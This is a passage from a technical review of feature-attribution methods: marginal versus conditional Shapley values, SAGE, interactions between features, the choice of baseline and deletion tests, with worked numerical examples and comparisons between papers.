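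The program never reads x₂, so changing x₂ would not change the output, and the marginal answer correctly reflects this. The conditional answer correctly reflects that X₂ is as informative as X₁, since either bit is enough to predict the output with certainty. If the label also equals X₁, then p(Y=1|X₂=1) is 1, and the marginal value of 0.5 is the wrong probability for the label.

The two methods disagree more on a second model, 11x₁ − 10x₂. It has the same outputs as x₁ on the two inputs that occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so conditional filling-in gives the same attributions as before, 0.25 and 0.25. Marginal filling-in gives 5.5 and −5 because it also uses the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur and where the outputs are 11 and −10. Using these inputs looks like a defect if the aim is to explain ordinary predictions, but only the marginal attributions give any sign that the model would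 go badly wrong if the copying ever failed.

### The case for marginal filling-in

The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, then approximated it with the marginal expectation by assuming the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues think v(S) should be defined as the marginal expectation instead.

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between observing a value and setting it, which they take from Judea Pearl's work on causality. When we observe that X₁ is high, we also learn about the features correlated with it, but we don't when we set X₁ to a high value, because setting it leaves the other features unchanged. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that the program receives, and only those numbers cause the output. If we set the inputs in S to x_S, the others keep their usual joint distribution, which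 gives marginal filling-in.

This approach doesn't require knowing what causes what in the outside world. But Y in the argument is the program's output, not the true label, so the conclusion doesn't cover what the features reveal about the true label.

They also ran tests on linear models, defining the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's departure from its mean. They used simulated data with three and ten features, and smartphone sensor recordings, where they trained models to predict one randomly chosen feature from three others. The marginal attributions came closer to the correct ones. But for a linear model, the attribution they defined as correct is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal attributions could differ from it only through estimation error.

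### The case for conditional filling-in

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, keep the 2017 definition and try to compute it properly. They want v(S) to be close to the prediction f(x) when we know only part of x, and the conditional expectation is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Features in real data are very rarely independent, and Aas et al. warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

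Suppose a lender's risk score is the sum of debt and late payments, both standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and a joint normal distribution. An applicant has a debt of 1 and late payments of 0, the average, so her score is 1. Under marginal filling-in, debt gets 1 and late payments get 0. Under conditional filling-in, her expected late payments given her debt are 0.5, so v is 1.5 for debt alone, 0 for late payments alone and 1 for both. Debt then gets ½ × (1.5 + 1) = 1.25, and late payments get ½ × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25.

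The negative score makes sense as information, because an average number of late payments is a good sign for someone with this much debt. A feature can therefore get a nonzero score for an average value. In a linear model, a mean baseline or expected gradients would give that value a score of zero.

In their simulations with a linear model and three normally distributed features, every method that allowed for dependence between features beat the original SHAP approximation once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured error as the distance from the conditional Shapley values, so this test also assumed that those values were the right ones. It shows that marginal values are poor estimates of conditional ones, which Janzing and colleagues wouldn't dispute.

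The other main complaint about marginal filling-in is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) credits this objection to Frye and colleagues and mainly uses conditional values. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, also warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent. Many users nonetheless get marginal values without choosing them, because the more popular package, shap, mainly estimates marginal values, according to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025).

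Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values describe the model's functional form, which helps with debugging, while conditional values describe which information the predictions depend on. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers called this a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. There, they explained a mortality model that didn't use BMI, and conditional Shapley values still gave BMI high importance because it was correlated with features the model did use, such as arm circumference and blood pressure.

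Whether this is a fault depends on what someone wants to learn from the attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about an auditor checking that a model ignores a protected feature such as race. Even when the model does ignore it, the feature can get a large conditional attribution, leading the auditor to conclude wrongly that the model is sensitive to it. Chen and colleagues answer that an auditor may want to know whether the model relies on race through correlated features, which the marginal score of zero would hide. The conditional score can suggest such reliance, but it can't show which of the other features is responsible.

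### The axioms

Supporters often point out that only Shapley values satisfy a certain set of axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that the axioms hold for the function v(S), and that the corresponding statements about the model f can be false. The copied feature is one such case. The dummy axiom gives zero attribution to a feature that never changes v(S), but X₂ does change v(S) under conditional filling-in, even though it never changes f.

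They also argue that conditional values break linearity, the rule that attributions for a sum of two models should equal the sum of their attributions. Their example explains the input x = 5, y = 5, which is very rare. In all other records, x is 1 and y is equally often 1 or 2. When y is the only feature of the model y², it gets 25 − 2.5 = 22.5. In the model x, y gets nothing because it doesn't appear. Linearity would therefore give y 22.5 in the model y² + x, but with both features listed it gets only 13.25.

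This failure comes from changing the list of features halfway through. If x and y are both listed throughout, y gets 11.25 for the first model and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25 as they should. So the example is another case of the problem of unused features. The problem still matters in practice, because the trees in an ensemble often use different features, and Sundararajan and Najmi found large failures with only two small trees.

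Another of their examples can't be dismissed this way. The model is 100x + y, and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 increases the output from 100 to 101, yet y's conditional attribution falls from 16.1 to −7.9. Someone who read these scores as effects would conclude that raising y lowers the output. The scores are still correct as information about the output, since y = 0 guarantees that x = 1, which adds 100. With marginal filling-in, y's score rises from −0.67 to 0.33.

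Marginal filling-in can violate the symmetry axiom by giving different attributions to features that the model treats alike. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2, and we explain the input (2, 2). If X₁ is 2 in 90% of records and X₂ is 2 in only 20%, their attributions are 0.1 and 0.8. Conditional filling-in gives the same result because the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues don't consider this a problem, and they seem right. The attributions explain why the output differs from its average, and an unusual value contributes more to that difference than a common one.

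### Estimating conditional values

Marginal filling-in needs only a sample of records, but conditional filling-in needs records that match the input on every feature in S. With continuous measurements, such as the height of 5.879 feet that Chen and colleagues give as an example, the input itself may be the only match.

Averaging the records that match the known features fails completely when no two records share a value for any feature. Knowing any one feature then singles out the input, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference in output. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model.

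Sundararajan and Najmi showed this with a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of the ten features, yet the other seven also got nonzero attributions. After the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. Treating patients with close values as matches helped, but the attributions then depended on the definition of "close", and the researchers saw no clear way to choose one.

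Aas and colleagues weight each training record by its distance from the input on the known features, with a bandwidth that sets how fast the weights fall off. A small bandwidth makes the average noisy because it depends on a few near neighbours, while a very large one weights all records equally, which turns the method into marginal filling-in. The method worked well when S had up to about three features. For larger sets, they got better results by assuming a normal distribution or by using a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal distribution only for the dependence between features.

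Chen and colleagues prefer two neural network approaches by Frye and colleagues. One trains a generative model to draw the missing features given the known ones. The other trains a surrogate model to predict the original model's output when some features are hidden. Frye and colleagues found the surrogate more accurate. With real data, though, nobody knows the true conditional expectations, so it is hard to judge how accurate any of these estimates are.

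Recent work has made the calculation much faster. The conditional value is the prediction of f(x) from the features in S that has the smallest squared error, so any good regression method can estimate it. This normally requires training a separate model for each of the 2ⁿ subsets. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this by using TabPFN, a network that other researchers had already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes a new table as context and makes predictions from it without further training.

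They compared methods on five real datasets, scoring each method by the squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S), averaged over subsets and test records, so lower is better. On measurements of abalone, a shellfish, where the features had an average correlation of 0.89, TabPFN scored about 1.14 and marginal filling-in scored 8.68. On a version of the same data with one more feature, TabPFN beat the previous best method by 3.3% and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, although it ran on a graphics processor and the older method didn't. Census data with 14 features, which give 16,384 subsets, still took about three days.

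When the model being explained was a random forest trained on wine data, separately trained random forests scored 0.071 (lower is better), while the separately applied versions of TabPFN scored between 0.129 and 0.145. Marginal filling-in, which ignores the dependence between features, also scored 0.145, so some versions of TabPFN did no better on this dataset. These results don't fit Olsen and Christensen's claim that TabPFN is only marginally worse than the best method where it doesn't win. The researchers did expect TabPFN to do worse on models with abrupt jumps in their output, and they recommend estimating conditional values with a method similar to the model being explained.

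Other recent papers build in more structure. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses copulas to develop an estimator for continuous features. *RelShap* (2026) uses known relations between features. In its example, the model is αx₁ + βx₂, and x₁ determines x₂. When only x₁ is known, the method fills in the matching x₂, so half of x₂'s credit under marginal filling-in moves to x₁. When only x₂ is known, the method still draws x₁ at random, so it can produce impossible pairs.

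### From predictions to bits

All these values measure changes in the model's output. To measure information about the label, v(S) has to involve the label too. Covert and colleagues do this with SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which scores features over a whole dataset. They define the value of S as the reduction in the model's average loss from knowing those features:

v(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)]

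Here f_S is the prediction after conditional filling-in, and f_∅ is the average prediction. With log loss, ℓ is −log₂ of the probability the prediction assigns to the actual label.

If the model is optimal, f(x) = p(Y|x), and v(S) turns out to be the mutual information between the label and the features in S:

1. Conditional filling-in gives f_S(x_S) = p(Y|x_S) and f_∅ = p(Y).
2. The loss with no features is E[−log₂ p(Y)] = H(Y).
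3. The loss with the features in S is E[−log₂ p(Y|X_S)] = H(Y|X_S).
4. Therefore v(S) = H(Y) − H(Y|X_S) = I(Y;X_S).

For a single input, the expected reduction in loss is D(p(Y|x_S)‖p(Y)), the same divergence that measures how much information a baseline contains about its own label.

Adding feature i to S raises the value by I(Y;Xᵢ|X_S), the information about Y that the feature adds to the features already in S. A feature's SAGE score is the average of this increase over all orders in which the features can be added. With an optimal model, the scores are never negative and sum to I(X;Y).

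When the model isn't optimal, the loss in step 3 has a second part. Besides H(Y|X_S), it includes the average divergence of the model's predictions from the right ones, and step 2 changes in the same way:

v(S) = I(Y;X_S) + D(p(Y)‖f_∅) − E[D(p(Y|X_S)‖f_S(X_S))]

The last term is always at least as large as the one before it, because averaging two sets of distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. So v(S) is at most I(Y;X_S), and it can be far below. Suppose the label matches a fair bit X three times in four, so that X carries 0.189 bits about it, and an overconfident model gives the matching label a probability of 0.99. The model's average loss is 1.67 bits with X, but 1 bit without it, when the model predicts its average of 50:50. The value of X is therefore −0.67 bits.

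This makes SAGE useful for finding faults. Covert and colleagues took a model trained on a bank's marketing data and shifted the month by one in a test set. The month's SAGE score was much lower on that set than on the validation data, which pointed to the corrupted feature.

With marginal filling-in, even an optimal model's scores can miss information that a feature carries about the label. In the copied-feature example, with the label equal to X₁, X₂ carries one bit about the label. But when X₁ is filled in marginally, the prediction is 0.5 whatever X₂ is, so X₂ gets a value of 0 bits. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional filling-in, but their program uses marginal draws because these are much easier to compute. They acknowledge that the scores then reflect the information in each feature less and the model's mechanism more, and they encourage work to make this approximation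 unnecessary.

They also checked how well the scores track predictive power by retraining models on several thousand subsets of features and comparing each model's performance with the total score of its features. The correlation was 0.99 for the bank's data, 0.98 for bicycle rentals and 0.96 for credit quality, but only 0.86 for breast cancer genes and 0.49 for handwritten digits. Marginal draws may partly explain the weaker results, and adding up the scores may too, since a sum can't represent features that overlap or only work together.

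## How do interactions between features affect what an attribution shows?

Features interact when their joint effect on the output is not the sum of their separate effects. In the standard example, exclusive-or, two fair, independent bits X₁ and X₂ determine a label Y, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Each label has a probability of ½. Learning only one bit doesn't change this, because the other bit is still equally likely to match it or not. Learning both bits determines the label.

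Building a baseline one feature at a time can produce one that is not neutral. The value 0 is uninformative for X₁ alone and for X₂ alone, but the baseline (0, 0) has the label 0 with certainty. Its label distribution is 1 bit from the label frequencies, the maximum for two equally common labels. The same is true of the other three inputs, so no actual input is neutral.

Using the midpoint (½, ½) as the baseline doesn't avoid the problem, because the output there depends on what the model does between the inputs it was trained on. Both x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ and |x₁ − x₂| compute exclusive-or correctly for all four inputs, but at the midpoint the first gives ½ and the second gives 0. No data can show which is right.

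For the input (1, 0), the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), only x₁ differs, so the attributions are (1, 0). With the baseline (1, 1), only x₂ differs, so they are (0, 1). Averaging baseline Shapley values over all four inputs gives (0.25, 0.25), because the other two baselines give both features zero. Someone who saw only the attributions (1, 0) might conclude that x₂ is irrelevant, although flipping it would reverse the prediction.

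### Expanding a function around a baseline

The size of an interaction depends on the baseline too. For any baseline (a, b), the product x₁x₂ can be expanded as

x₁x₂ = ab + b(x₁ − a) + a(x₂ − b) + (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b)

The first term is the output at the baseline. The next two are the separate effects of changing x₁ and x₂, and the last is their interaction. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), both separate effects are 0 and the interaction is 1, because changing only one feature leaves the product at 0. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5), all three are 0.25. Raising either feature alone takes the output from 0.25 to 0.5, and raising both adds 0.25 beyond the two separate effects.

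Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, extend this expansion to any function. With v(T) again standing for the output when only the features in T have their actual values, the interaction term of a group S is

Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

For two features, this is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). The term is zero whenever any feature in the group equals its baseline value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that no other way of assigning terms to all the groups meets four conditions:

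1. The terms add up to f(x) − f(x').
2. A group gets zero if the model ignores one of its features.
3. Adding a function whose term for a group is zero doesn't change that group's term.
4. A group gets zero if the output stays constant while its features vary and all the others are at baseline.

The fourth condition treats a feature at its baseline value as absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, in which case this kind of explanation may be unsuitable.

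For exclusive-or at the input (1, 0), the expansion gives the following.

| Baseline | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) |

Against (0, 0), even a method that reports interactions reports none, because x₂ equals its baseline value. Only averaging over a reference distribution gives the expected result, with the whole difference of 0.5 assigned to the interaction and nothing to either feature separately, so it describes this model better than any single baseline input does. The averaged Shapley values still do not reveal the interaction, since an additive model could produce the same pair.

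A model without interactions is much less sensitive to the baseline. Suppose f is a constant plus a separate function fᵢ(xᵢ) for each feature. Switching feature i from its baseline value to its actual value then changes the output by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x'ᵢ), whatever the other features are, so this difference is the feature's baseline Shapley value. IG gives the same score if each fᵢ is differentiable, as Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*. Replacing the baseline x' with another baseline x'' changes the score by fᵢ(x'ᵢ) − fᵢ(x''ᵢ), which is the same for every input because it doesn't depend on xᵢ.

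With the product, the change in score depends on the input. The Shapley value of x₁ is its separate effect plus half the interaction, or ½(x₁ − a)(x₂ + b). Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) lowers this score by 0.125 at the input (1, 1), raises it by 0.125 at (1, 0) and lowers it by 0.375 at (0, 1). The last two inputs had equal scores for x₁ before the move, and their scores now differ by 0.5. A lender who ranks applicants by the score for debt can therefore ignore the choice of a single baseline only if debt doesn't interact with any other feature in the model.

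### Neutral baselines and mixed inputs

Even if the prediction at the baseline x' is neutral, predictions for inputs that combine features of x' and x may not be. Shapley values depend on those predictions too.

Suppose a loan fraud model gives log-odds of −2.20 when an applicant's stated salary fits her job, and 0 when it doesn't. Nearly all salaries fit, and one application in ten is fraudulent, so −2.20 is the neutral prediction. The baseline is a junior clerk with a low salary, and the applicant is a director with a high one, so both get −2.20. To divide the difference of zero between job and salary, the program also runs the model on a clerk with a director's salary and a director with a clerk's salary, and both get log-odds of 0. Each feature raises the log-odds by 2.20 if it is switched first and lowers them by 2.20 if it is switched second. These changes average to zero, so both features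 score zero.

In an additive model, the output for a mixed input, which takes some features from x and the rest from the baseline x', can differ from the baseline output only by the separate effects of the features switched. When features interact, a mixed input can also contain evidence that is in neither x nor x', such as the mismatch between salary and job. Integrated gradients doesn't evaluate the model on these two mismatched applications, but the points on its straight line also combine x and x', and their outputs needn't be neutral.

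### Redundancy and synergy

The same loss of detail occurs when attributions divide information about the label rather than the model's output. Let the value of a set of features S be I(Y;X_S), the information those features carry about the label Y. In the copied-feature example, where X₁, X₂ and Y are always equal, either feature alone provides the full bit, whereas with exclusive-or neither feature alone provides any information.

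| | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied feature | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Information theory calls the overlap in the first case redundancy and the information available only from both features together in the second case synergy. Someone who stopped collecting X₂ would lose no information about the label in the case of the copied feature, but with exclusive-or, X₁ would become useless. A feature's Shapley share is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. These amounts are 1 and 0 for the copy and 0 and 1 for exclusive-or, so the shares are the same in both cases.

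Subtracting the two separate values from the joint value distinguishes these cases, giving −1 bit for the copied feature and +1 bit for exclusive-or. But redundancy and synergy can cancel. Let A, B and C be three fair coin tosses. X₁ records A and B, X₂ records A and C, and the label records A and whether B and C differ. Each feature alone provides 1 bit about the label and the two together provide 2 bits, so the subtraction gives zero. Two unrelated features that each provide 1 bit would give the same result.

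Redundancy also changes how credit for an interaction is divided among features. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) worked out how adding an exact copy of a feature changes the attributions under conditional filling-in. When their formulas are applied to information, adding X₃, a copy of X₂, to the exclusive-or example raises the share of X₁ from ½ to ⅔ of a bit, because X₁ adds its bit whenever X₂ or X₃ comes before it, which happens in four of the six orders. X₂ and X₃ get ⅙ each, so together they get less than X₂ did alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore reach different figures, depending on whether the auditor lists an exact copy of a sensitive feature as a separate feature.

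### Ways to divide an interaction

Every method that gives one score per feature has to divide the interaction terms among the features. The baseline Shapley value splits each term equally among the features it involves. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients splits a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, provided each feature is measured from its baseline.

This explains why the Shapley value and integrated gradients disagree on f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1). Expanded around (0, 0), the function is x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³, and its terms at this input are 125, 75, 15 and 1. Both methods give the 125 to x₁ and the 1 to x₂. The Shapley value adds half of 75 and half of 15 to the score of x₁, for a total of 170. Integrated gradients adds two thirds of 75 and one third of 15, for a total of 180.

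For continuous features, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer the way integrated gradients divides an interaction to the way the Shapley value does. Their example is the function x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at the input (2, 2). The Shapley value assigns half of the output to each feature, while integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of it to x₁. They find the equal split unsophisticated because the function is much steeper in x₁.

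But exponents depend on which measurements the data includes. The cost of tiling a square floor is the side length squared times the price per square metre. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes two thirds of the cost to the side length. If the data lists area instead of side length, the cost is area times price, and area gets only half. The Shapley value gives half either way, because it uses only the outputs with each feature at its baseline or actual value. Equal shares are also easy to justify here, since the cost would be zero if either factor were zero.

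Feng and colleagues proved that integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value always agree on a plain product of features, with any baseline. For x₁x₂², their formulas imply that the scores of x₁ differ by (x₁ − x'₁)(x₂ − x'₂)²/6, so the difference shrinks quickly as the baseline approaches the input. They also fitted small networks to 10,000 simulated records. When the true function was additive, the methods agreed on it but disagreed on the fitted network, though the disagreements weren't large. They recommend the baseline Shapley value for tabular data, mainly because integrated gradients can't handle decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

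A method can also report interactions instead of dividing them among single features. The Shapley–Taylor index scores every group of features up to a chosen size, such as pairs, and splits the terms of larger groups equally among the groups of that size. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice to score pairs. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), it gives the pair 0.5 and each feature alone 0.25, although neither feature has an effect on its own against that baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct this by assigning the terms for single features and pairs directly and using the method only for larger groups.

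All of these reports grow quickly with the number of features. An image with 10,000 pixels has about 50 million pairs of pixels, and even a complete list of pairs would depend on the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best and advise choosing one to suit the goal.

### Between integrated gradients and Shapley values

Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, combine the two ways of dividing an interaction. Their method works as follows:

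1. Put the features in a random order and cut the order into groups of equal size.
2. Start at the baseline and switch one group at a time to its actual values.
3. For each switch, pick a random point on the straight line between the inputs before and after it. Compute the gradient there and multiply it by the change in each switched feature.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the results.

This method estimates integrated gradients when all the features are in one group, and the baseline Shapley value when each feature has its own group. The exact version satisfies completeness for any group size, and the sampled version satisfies it on average.

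Switching values in groups saves a lot of time. One pass over an image with ResNet50, a network for classifying photographs, took 696 seconds with single values and 0.23 seconds with eight groups. On small pictures of clothing, the results with eight or more groups came very close to the baseline Shapley value after 10,000 orders. The researchers couldn't check this as thoroughly on photographs because a reliable reference would have taken too long to compute.

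Eight groups are enough even for an image with thousands of values, because two given features fall into the same group only about one time in eight. When they do, their interaction is divided as in integrated gradients. Otherwise, the whole interaction goes to whichever feature is switched later, so on average they get equal shares. For x₁²x₂ with a baseline of zeros, x₁ gets about 52% of the output, compared with 50% under the Shapley value and 67% under integrated gradients. The approximation could be worse for interactions among many features, because several of them are more likely to share a group.

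Schut and colleagues also set the highest-ranked values to zero one by one and measured the average probability of the predicted class, so a lower score is better. On ResNet50, their method scored 0.014, integrated gradients 0.060 and a random ranking 0.160. Zero, which here means the average colour of the training images, was also the baseline for both methods. The test therefore runs the network on mixtures of the image and the baseline, the same kind of input that the baseline Shapley value uses. The method that does better can change when pixels are removed in a different way. When the researchers computed attributions with a black baseline but deleted pixels by turning them white, integrated gradients scored 0.080 and their method 0.183.

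They also computed attributions for a picture of a toucan using black, white, average-colour, noise and blurred baselines. The network gave "toucan" a probability below 0.5% for all five baselines, so the attributions summed to nearly the same total, but the maps looked different. Interactions may be part of the reason, but an additive model could also produce different attributions with the same total, as it did with the lender's two neutral baselines.

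### Learning a baseline from interactions

If some baselines produce more interaction terms than others, a researcher could choose the one that produces the fewest. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) do this in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. They reason that setting a feature to its baseline value should remove every interaction it takes part in and create no new ones, and that the simplest account is probably the closest to how the network works.

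Their example is f = w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input (3, 4), where the output is w. With the baseline (2, 3), the only term is the interaction, and each feature gets a Shapley value of w/2. With the baseline (1, 1), there are four terms: 2w for the baseline output, −4w for x₁, −3w for x₂ and 6w for the interaction. The Shapley values are −w for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In general, a product measured from m wrong baseline values can split into as many as 2ᵐ terms.

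The second pair of scores correctly divides the change from 2w at (1, 1) to w at (3, 4), although Ren and colleagues call it incorrect. They have shown only that one comparison has a shorter description than the other, and a user may still have good reasons to ask about (1, 1).

The simplest baseline also may not be neutral. Suppose a label is 1 only when two fair bits are both 1, so the right model is x₁x₂ and the label is 1 a quarter of the time. Expanding the model around the baseline (0, 0) gives a single interaction term, but at that baseline the model predicts the label 0 with certainty, which is 0.415 bits from the label frequencies.

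Counting the terms for all 2ⁿ groups is impractical, so the researchers use the fact that a wrong baseline mostly breaks large interactions into smaller ones. They adjust the baseline by gradient descent to reduce the effect of switching a feature when only a limited share of the others have their actual values. The limit is 20% of the features for images and 50% for tables.

The shortcut also affects which baseline is learned in models without interactions. If f is linear, the penalty is the sum of |wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)| over the data, which is smallest when each x'ᵢ is the median of feature i. The learned baseline would then be the median record, chosen because it is close to the data, even though there are no interactions to remove.

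On 100 artificial functions of yes-or-no features, the method found the right value for at least 98% of the features. On a second set of functions, it found the right value for 87% to 92%, depending on the starting values and the penalty. In another test, all of its Shapley values were correct, compared with 83% for a zero baseline and 73% for a mean baseline.

These tests define a correct baseline as one that switches interactions off. The program searches for that kind of baseline, so the tests show that its search works. For single features, the correct baseline can also depend on how the function is written. One of the test functions contains the term 1.15(x₅ − 0.91). In the tests, the right baseline for this term is 0.91, and the right score is about 0.10 when x₅ = 1. The same term could be written as 1.15x₅ − 1.05, which would suggest a baseline of 0 and a score of 1.15.

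The right baseline is unknown for real images, so the researchers masked parts of an image and measured how much interaction remained or newly appeared, relative to the original amount. They subtracted the amount found in white noise, and lower scores are better.

| Masking method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
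| Conditional filling-in | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline did best on both, but each column comes from only 20 images, and the method was designed to reduce this kind of quantity. The mean did well on digits but worst on photographs, which suggests that no simple constant removes interactions reliably. Ren and colleagues list heavy computation as their method's shortcoming.

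### What additive scores cannot support

Kumar and colleagues doubt that dividing the output among features is useful when a model isn't additive. Their main example is a product of d independent features, each with a mean of zero. The average output stays at zero until every feature is known, so each feature gets an equal share, f(x)/d. At the input (10, 2), both features get 10, even though one value is five times the other.

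The shares are equal partly because of the reference. If both features had a mean of 1, the same input would give 13.5 and 5.5. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would also give equal shares, because it agrees with the Shapley value on plain products. One can defend the equal shares on the same grounds as for the tiled floor, but the objection still applies for anyone who reads the scores as a measure of how unusual or influential each value is.

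Kumar and colleagues also borrow an example about a beetle species that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People asked to explain the long wings prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If the baseline is a beetle with neither mutation, raised outside those temperatures, the Shapley value for a long-winged beetle with both mutations gives the temperature ⅔ and each mutation ⅙. For a long-winged beetle with only one mutation, the temperature and the mutation get ½ each. The temperature's score differs between the two beetles even though it is equally necessary in both.

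Two further papers compare Shapley values with rules, where a rule is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A feature is irrelevant if it appears in no rule. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero scores while relevant ones get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of features.

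An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score. Suppose the output is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise, with all four inputs equally common. For the input (0, 1), x₂ is irrelevant because x₁ = 0 guarantees an output of 0. But when x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the average output from 0.25 to 0.5, and x₂ gets a score of 0.125. This score fairly describes how x₂ changes the average, and is misleading only if someone takes a nonzero score to mean that the prediction needed that feature.

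Scores are also a poor guide to action. Kumar and colleagues consider f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a score of 2. Raising x further would lower her output, which is already at its maximum, though she might infer the opposite from her positive score. The function 2x also has an average of 0 and gives her the same output and score, but raising x would increase that output. The two scores are equal because completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output and the average, and each function has only one feature.

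A more relevant baseline doesn't solve this when features interact. In the exclusive-or example, someone at (1, 0) who compares herself with (0, 1) gets a score of 0 for each bit, yet changing either bit alone would change her outcome. Kumar and colleagues explain that the effect of changing one feature from its actual value is only one of the effects that the Shapley value averages.

Schut and colleagues cite a more general result, published by Bilodeau and colleagues in 2024, that no method satisfying completeness and linearity can do better than random guessing at recourse or at detecting spurious features. Recourse means finding a change that would improve the outcome, and a spurious feature is one that the model shouldn't rely on.

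Schut and colleagues reply that their method satisfies both properties and still does well when they delete pixels, so the properties limit some tasks and not others. They advise users to decide what they want to see and check that the method's properties suit it. Their deletion finding is compatible with the 2024 result, because deletion replaces features with chosen reference values, while recourse can involve values outside the attribution's comparison. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would get her the loan would do better to rerun the model with the debt removed and any other features that the payment would change updated.

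## Can tests show which baseline is better?

Researchers usually test an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes. The two most common versions of this test are deletion and insertion. Deletion starts from the actual input and replaces the features one at a time, beginning with the highest-ranked. Its score is the sum of the outputs after each replacement, so a low score means the output fell early. Insertion starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the features in the same order. A high insertion score is better because it means the output rose early.

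Both tests replace each removed feature with a chosen value, so each test has its own baseline. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 3), the attributions against the baseline (0, 0) are (2, 3), so x₂ ranks first. Against (0, 2), they are (2, 1), so x₁ ranks first. The table gives the deletion scores for both rankings.

| Baseline for the attributions | Feature removed first | Score if the test fills in (0, 0) | Score if the test fills in (0, 2) |
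|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₂ | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| (0, 2) | x₁ | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

Lower is better, so each baseline wins the test that uses it. Insertion gives the same two winners.

With a linear model, no ranking of features can get a better (lower) deletion score than the ranking by attributions against the test's own baseline. Replacing feature i with the baseline value bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient. This drop is also the feature's attribution against the baseline b. The score is lowest when the features with the largest drops are replaced first, which is the order this ranking gives.

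Networks aren't linear, but in the tests by Sturmfels and colleagues and by Schut and colleagues, the results also depended on how the test removed pixels.

### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied this dependence on a large scale. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet images. They repeated it with 11 ways of removing a pixel:

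- a constant colour, which could be zero, the dataset's mean or median, the image's own mean, or a random colour
- uniform or normally distributed noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- the image's frequencies with either their strengths or their phases scrambled

The ranking of the methods varied so much between schemes that a researcher could choose a scheme to favour a particular method. Rankings were just as unstable for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image in patches.

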